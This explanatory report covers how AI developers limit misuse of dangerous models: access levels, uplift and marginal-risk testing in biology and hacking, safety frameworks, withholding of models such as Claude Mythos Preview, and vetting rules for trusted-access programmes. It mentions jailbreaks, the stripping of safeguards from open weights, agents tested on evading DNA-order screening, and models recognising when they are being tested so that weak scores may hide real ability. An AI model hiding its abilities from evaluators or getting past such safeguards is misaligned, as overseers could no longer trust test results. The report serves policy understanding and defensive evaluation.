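# Controlling dangerous AI models: withholding, content moderation and defensive use

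## How AI models reach their users and where misuse can be stopped

Developers and governments use several measures to keep people from using AI models to cause harm, above all by breaking into computers or making biological or chemical weapons. A developer can withhold a model, either by not releasing it or by giving access only to vetted users. It can also release the model but block dangerous requests, which is usually called content moderation. Developers, companies and governments can also help the people who protect computer networks and public health, so that attacks fail more often or do less damage. Which of these measures remain possible depends largely on how users get access to the model and who has a copy of it.

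### Weights

A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using vast amounts of text and other data, until the model produces useful outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs far less, because they are computer files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model, study it, and change its behaviour by training it further (fine-tuning).

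The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests and get back answers without access to the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models.

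### From internal use to free download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. Four kinds of access matter most for misuse: internal use, use by selected partners, a public hosted service, and downloadable weights.

A developer that keeps a model for its own staff can filter, monitor, alter or delete it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for models at this stage. The company confines them to sealed-off environments during research and monitors them closely once employees start using them. The remaining outside threat is theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.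 A thief would have roughly what an open-weight release provides, possibly without any of the precautions a developer takes before publishing.

The next option is to release the model only to selected partners. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In June, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI was opening its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the US government had approved, as a temporary step before wider release. If partners use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can still monitor them, change the model or cut off their access. If they receive the weights, the developer has to rely on them to keep the weights private. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Meta's first Llama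 model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

Nearly anyone can use a public hosted service, either through an application such as a chatbot or through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests from their own software. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the provider can still update the safety filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke a customer's access, or shut the system down. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic took two hosted models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

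This control has drawbacks for users, since the provider can see what they type and can exclude them through pricing or eligibility rules. It is also imperfect, because some users find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

Once the weights are available for download, the developer cannot do any of the things on Zhang's list. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can take a copy down, and Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual misusers. It does little to stop a motivated person, because others may already have stored or reposted the files. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, so it has to take any measures against misuse before release.

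There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can inspect the model, hospitals or law firms can run it without sending confidential data to another company, and people with little money can adapt it to languages and tasks that large developers neglect. Also, people who download the largest open-weight models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, can do little with them without the computing hardware to run them.

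### Misuse and dual use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents, incompetence, and harm that a model causes without anyone intending it. They admit that "harmful" is value-laden, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful.

Misuse is hard to prevent because most of the abilities in question are dual-use, meaning they can serve both good and bad purposes. One example is finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that can let an intruder in. At the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, as well as some that they had not. The same list of flaws could help a maintainer repair the software or a criminal break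 into it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, wrote that AI built to find flaws for defenders "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes".

Biology has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts when troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Such help is valuable to a vaccine researcher whose experiment keeps failing, but it might also be valuable to someone trying to make a weapon.

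Restrictions tend to affect legitimate users as well as malicious ones. A filter that blocks virology questions may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and concede that a restriction can easily reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They still think restrictions on capabilities are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

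### What a model can do and what it will do

A model's capability is what it can do when a skilled person with suitable tools gets the best out of it. Its willingness, which here implies nothing about an inner attitude, is what it will do for a given user as the provider has set it up. A model may refuse to do something it is fully capable of doing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. A refusal from Fable is therefore evidence of its safeguards and reveals very little about what the underlying model can do.

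Developers reduce a model's willingness to help with misuse by training it to refuse, and by adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. To reduce its capability, they have to change what it has learned, for instance by removing material from its training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2. The difference matters most when the model's weights are public. A filter outside the model works only if users leave it on, and Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could easily disable its safety filter. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them.

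AI capabilities in the relevant fields have advanced quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. To judge how much such an ability adds to the danger, researchers consider uplift (how much a model improves on the tools a person already has) and marginal risk (how much a release adds to what existing models, search engines and books already make possible).

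### Attackers and defenders

The same restriction can stop one person and barely inconvenience another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of release decisions built around three groups.

Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Their number grows as access becomes cheaper and simpler. A modest obstacle, such as a refusal or an identity check, may deter them.

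Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, can look for another model or tool with equivalent capabilities. They might steal weights, buy access through an intermediary, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or wait for a foreign competitor to release something comparable. Commey assumes such attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

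Defenders are the people and organisations that repair software and protect systems. Some are large companies with early access to the best models, but many are volunteers or small teams who lack the money to buy access and will not steal it. A restriction aimed at attackers can therefore delay these defenders too.

Real attackers do not divide so neatly. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, sorts attackers into five tiers in its work on the theft of model weights. In Zhang's summary, the second-lowest tier is one person with security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the highest is a priority operation by one of the world's most capable cyber institutions. Developers' own safety policies vary widely in the attackers they describe. Magic, an AI developer, specifies an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of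 computing power. Amazon's policy on chemical and biological weapons refers only to "a non-subject matter expert", and Nvidia's describes no attacker. A group may also be skilled in one field but not in another, since a team of expert hackers may not know how to culture a virus.

### The course of an attack

Bernardi and colleagues work through a case of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people. The criminal wants sensitive files from a company, such as an arms manufacturer.

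Misuse begins with someone's intention to cause harm. Nothing a developer does to its model affects this stage, but a credible threat of punishment may.

The next stage is planning, when the criminal wants a model to write convincing messages to hundreds of employees. If capable models are withheld, the criminal must write the messages by hand or find a substitute. If the model is hosted, moderation can also help. The model may refuse, a classifier may flag the request, or the provider may notice the pattern and close the account. These measures may fail, because a request for a persuasive business email looks innocent on its own.

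The criminal also needs the names and contact details of staff, which the company can make harder to obtain. Getting materials is a much greater obstacle for someone making a biological or chemical weapon, since a design is useless without physical ingredients and the skill to handle them. Export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, therefore focus more on chemicals and their precursors than on information. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also screen orders for dangerous sequences.

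Execution begins when the attacker sends the messages, and from then on stopping the attack depends mostly on the target's defences. Trained employees may recognise the deception, software may warn them, and the company may require a second person's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Moderation can still help if the attack relies on a hosted model while it is under way. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service as it runs. The provider can disrupt this malware by suspending the attacker's account.

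If a criminal steals a company's files, worse harm may follow, for example if a foreign state buys them and uses them to copy a weapon. The company can prepare for this by planting false documents among the real ones. An AI provider that can trace text back to the user who generated it may also help the police find the criminal.

Security specialists have long divided attacks into stages, any of which defenders can try to interrupt. The Cyber Kill Chain, a framework from the arms company Lockheed Martin, lists seven. AI changes the balance between early and late interventions. Withholding and moderation come early and can prevent harm altogether, but they work only on models that a cautious developer controls, while defence comes later and works whichever model the attacker used.

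Bernardi and colleagues expect the early interventions to weaken as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They conclude that society must adapt to dangerous capabilities as well as restrict them. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence so far on how well most adaptation measures work against AI-related harms.

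As of December 2026, the most capable models are under tighter control than the public ones, and developers are still finding out what they can do. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their unreleased models had led researchers to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models. They also warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. In February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

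## Measuring how much a model would help an attacker

Restrictions also burden legitimate users, so a developer or government needs a way to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to justify them. Evaluators test what the model can do, but a model that can explain how viruses copy themselves, for example, may add nothing to what a textbook offers. They therefore also try to measure how much the model would help someone who wanted to cause harm, and how much its release would add to the existing danger.

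### Uplift and marginal risk

To measure uplift, an evaluator chooses a type of person, a task, and the tools the person would use without the model, then measures how much better the person does with the model. If 10% of novices complete a task using a search engine and 20% complete it when they also have the model, the model has doubled their success rate. Other choices can give very different results, since the same model might greatly help a biology graduate but do little for someone with no laboratory experience.

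Marginal risk concerns society as a whole. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much risk open-weight models add relative to older technologies, closed models or some other reference point. Their framework, which they based on threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
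2. Establish how much risk already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds a risk which existing tools do not already pose and existing defences do not already handle.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two examples themselves. They judged that open-weight image generators posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people, because non-experts could use them to target a particular person and few defences looked workable. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and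 defenders could use the models too. In judging this risk low, they assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence, which was easier to assume in 2024 than it is now.

A model's marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a Chinese model with downloadable weights had matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks. If another developer now publishes a similar model, its marginal risk is small, because attackers can already download Kimi. Each developer can make this argument by pointing to the previous release, even as the total danger grows. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also has no method for weighing risks against benefits. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk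 Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Expert question sets

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of difficult questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material.

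On December 2, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, published the latest scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's newest model about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model did equally well on an updated version of the test that makes shortcuts harder. It scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio switched off biological classifiers for the VCT and excluded questions that the model refused. The score therefore describes the model's knowledge, and a member of the public would get less help.

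A very low score on the VCT would be reassuring, because a model that cannot diagnose a failed experiment is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker. A high score is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether a person could use the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by having novices answer biology questions with or without AI. On the VCT, novices who had only the internet averaged 5.1%, and those who also had AI averaged 27.7%, which is above the expert baseline. Across all the tests, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of a 4.16-fold improvement appears to be an odds ratio, which would explain why it is larger than the ratio of those percentages.

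Other tests have the model do the task itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write code for laboratory robots, design DNA fragments and try to evade the screening of DNA orders. Every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. When the researchers ran one model's code on a real robot, the robot assembled the intended DNA. A robot like this could replace some of the manual skill that a novice lacks, though somebody still has to obtain the robot, supply it with materials and notice when it fails.

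### Laboratory trials

The best evidence on what novices can do in a laboratory comes from a randomised controlled trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Earlier laboratory studies, such as the pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were much smaller or shorter.

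In 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless materials. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to use.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

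Partial results mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis afterwards because low completion rates had weakened the planned one.

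Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons why models that outscore virologists did not help more. Experts phrase test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the chat logs, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and supplies for a later task. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show manual technique better than text does.

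The trial is weak evidence that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 forecasters and specialists surveyed beforehand had also expected higher rates than the trial found, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. The models are also more than a year old now. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

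A trial of novices cannot measure how much a model would help people with more training, who may be more worrying users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let experts test far more designs than before.

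### Cyber tests

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability more directly, because the model can carry out much of an attack itself. They often use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to take over.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute reported on the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. The institute also gave it ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times and was the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the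 institute reported that a later version completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The later version also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier one had failed to complete.

Both networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But no security team was watching this range either, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers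 had switched off its cyber safeguards.

Tests on real software avoid some of the doubts about simulations. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes how Mythos Preview found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The 1,000 runs that produced this and several other findings cost $20,000. In another Anthropic test, Mythos Preview built a working attack on part of the Firefox browser 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's previous best model. That test covered only one of the browser's layers of defence, and most of the successes relied on two flaws that Mozilla has since fixed.

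The best models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on models' attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest.

These tests show that a model can do work that used to require a skilled person. They do not directly measure uplift, because they do not compare how human hackers perform on the same tasks with and without the model. An amateur who can now get an expert's work for $50 would probably gain the most. A state agency with its own experts may benefit by being able to attack more targets at once.

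### How test results become restrictions

Many developers have written policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, that commit them in advance to act on test results. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Zhang describes the policies as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must apply specified safeguards. At a lower threshold, the company might have to admit only verified users, and at a higher one it might have to keep the model from public release. Nearly all the policies have thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

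OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, and OpenAI delayed public access as a result. Fortune (2026) reported that in one company test using 20 known serious flaws, Astra found two new ones and used them in an attack. The threshold is described in words, so OpenAI still had to judge whether such results met it.

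Biology is harder to judge because the results tend to be intermediate. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial in which the uplift was 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. Neither figure shows whether an attack has become likely.

Developers sometimes restrict a model because they cannot rule out that it is dangerous. When models failed easy tests, developers could be fairly confident that they would also fail at the harder task of helping to make a weapon. Once a model passes those tests, developers lose that reassurance but still have no proof that the model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models after tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. Zhang recounts that in February 2026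 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and warned that ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a model that does poorly on a test may still have the ability being measured.

Better evidence takes time to produce. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 but published the results in February 2026, when newer models were already available. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

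However, no test can prove a model safe, so a developer or government could use the same precautionary reasoning to restrict almost any capable model. The laboratory trial also suggests that the 2025 models may have been less useful to novices than their test scores implied. Precaution is easier to defend when the possible harm is a pandemic and the safeguard affects few legitimate users than when the restriction is broad and nobody has said what evidence would justify lifting it.

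### The objection that the information is already online

Critics of restrictions often argue that a model only repeats what anyone could find with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that accurate information about dangerous pathogens was already on the internet. They cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, and suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to carrying one out.

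The reply is that finding and applying the right information is hard, and a model can do much of that work. It can select what matters from hundreds of pages, adapt it to the user's equipment, correct mistakes, and keep coaching the user for weeks. A person with a search engine has to do all of this alone, often without knowing what to search for.

The computer-based study of novices supports the reply, since both groups had the internet and the group with AI did much better. Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, found something similar in its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, where 15 of 27 models gave at least one answer about weapons that went beyond what a competent searcher would find. But the critics have a stronger case on physical work. In the laboratory trial, AI helped people get further but didn't help more of them finish, and it sometimes misled them.

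The objection is much weaker for hacking. Nobody could have looked up the OpenBSD flaw, because nobody had published it. And an attacker whose model carries out the intrusion does not need to learn how to do it.

### Known cases of misuse

Hacking also provides the clearest real cases. Understanding AI cites a Bloomberg report that a hacker stole millions of tax and voter records from the Mexican government with Claude's help, and an Amazon report that Russian hackers used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds an espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely, which Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2025. AI did much of the attackers' work in these cases, but the reports do not establish what the same people would have achieved without it.

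There is less public evidence on biology. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of users who hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding a location is suspicious, but people may also do it because the service is not available where they live. The requests also don't show that anyone came close to making a weapon.

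Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 AI tools. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths. The count is good evidence that violent people use AI, but it does not show that AI caused those deaths. A chatbot gives a plotter almost no uplift if it tells them something a map would have shown, but a great deal if it gives them a working bomb design they could not have found or understood alone. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to read the conversations and judge what the plotter would have done without the chatbot.

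Some researchers think AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without giving them new abilities. Tech Against Terrorism argues that small contributions can still add up, especially when a chatbot encourages an isolated person over a long conversation. Its count probably misses cases, because prosecutions come months or years after the events. It would also miss people who run a downloaded model on their own computer, since they leave no record with a provider.

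## Holding a model back and admitting vetted users

When tests suggest that a model could help people do serious harm, its developer can keep it for its own staff permanently or delay its release until the safeguards are better. In a staged release, the developer publishes weaker versions first, or admits larger and larger groups of users, and looks for signs of misuse before going further. Under trusted access, the developer gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

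Developers often combine these methods. Keeping a model inside the company makes it hard for outsiders to misuse, but also prevents them from using it to repair software or develop medicines. Giving only vetted users access preserves some of those benefits, but the developer then has to decide whom to trust.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. The company feared that people would use it to write convincing fake news, so it withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights. Some researchers thought this was a wise precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

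In The Decoder's account, OpenAI began publishing larger and larger versions of the model in May. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told the US Congress in June that this staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. OpenAI published the full model in November. By then, the harms it had feared had not appeared, and comparable models were already available.

It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. For several years it did not, and most developers released their models once they had tested them and added safeguards.

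### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic returned to withholding when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the decision. The company believed the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already used it to find thousands of serious ones. It expected other developers, including some who might be less careful, to reach the same level before long, and it wanted defenders to start fixing their software before then. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to develop them on a less capable model first.

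Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* adds detail from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Before the limited launch, the company had been trying the model internally and with an even smaller group of outsiders. It had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and it chose the limited launch after hearing that group's feedback.

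Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing, which had eleven outside launch partners. Three were the big cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and two were the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The others were Apple, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to test their defences with simulated attacks. They agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

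Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers could not have paid these prices. Partners used the model through Anthropic's own API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it remained hosted and Anthropic could withdraw it.

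Access grew quickly despite some resistance. In spring 2026, Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* noted reports that the Trump administration was opposing a plan to add another 70 organisations. On June 2, after several weeks of discussions that included the US government, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they are based in more than 15 countries and work in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before using the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

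In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, and that the safeguards would also catch some legitimate security work. Anthropic had therefore accepted more mistakes affecting legitimate users, without solving the problem of telling good requests from bad ones. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, but a US government order soon made it temporarily unavailable.

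On October 6, Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to a much wider range of security workers and moved the Glasswing members into the program's top tier. The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. In six months, access to models of this class widened from about 50 chosen organisations to anyone who could pass the vetting, including individuals with an ordinary paid subscription.

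### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI took a different approach a week after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic had held back a model much better at hacking than its public ones, but OpenAI mainly held back a more permissive version of GPT-5.4, a model that the public could already use. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained this version, called GPT-5.4-Cyber, to refuse fewer security requests and gave it some extra abilities, such as analysing a finished program without access to its source code.

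The two companies also chose users differently. OpenAI said it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that centrally deciding "who gets to defend themselves" was neither practical nor appropriate, and that it should rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview.

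The contrast is smaller than it looks from those numbers. Most people in OpenAI's programme got existing models that interrupted their security work less often. Only the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI offered first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Axios had also learned in April that OpenAI was finishing a model similar to Mythos and planned to give it only to a small set of companies. The two developers may have disagreed less about whom to trust than their announcements suggested, since they were restricting models with different abilities.

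On April 16, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics used unpublished data to test how well it could predict what RNA sequences would do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. OpenAI first offered the model to qualified businesses in the United States, then extended the offer to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Early customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. American university laboratories can apply through a separate plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

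Individuals can join OpenAI's cyber programme on their own but cannot get access to GPT-Rosalind that way. One plausible reason is that many good security researchers work alone, while most biologists work in institutions that already have safety officers and rules about who may enter a laboratory. Just Security points out another difference. A defender who finds a software flaw can often use the same model to fix it, so early access directly reduces the danger. A drug company with GPT-Rosalind may do valuable research, but this does not usually protect anyone against a biological weapon. Trusted access in biology mainly spares legitimate scientists from restrictions meant for others.

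Those restrictions can be severe. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, Fable models at one stage blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so most researchers in those fields had to use the less capable Opus models. At the time, Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos models. Scientists can now apply for it.

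### How vetting works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, sets out the most detailed public rules. The programme has three tiers, and every tier includes the Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Responding to intrusions, studying malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, building exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
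| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants begin by proving who they are. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and what they want to use the model for.

They must also declare that they protect their accounts, because anyone who steals a vetted user's login gets that user's privileges. For Defense Access, the main requirements are multi-factor authentication and access keys that expire within a week. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting such keys and require phishing-resistant authentication. The higher tiers also require devices that the organisation controls and background checks on staff.

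A company that wants Red Team Access has to show that it does red-team work. A testing firm might provide a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A company's internal team must provide evidence of its security programme and its testers' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review each new applicant for Specialized Access in depth.

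According to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic may turn applicants down if it cannot confirm who they are or if their main business has little to do with defence. It also considers whether someone could divert the model to other uses or a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

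Approved users face fewer blocks on security work, but only within their tier. The programme does not loosen the safeguards on biology, and Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. By default, users may work only on their own organisation's systems. A security firm needs separate approval to work for clients. Those clients may see the finished report but cannot send requests to the model or read its raw answers.

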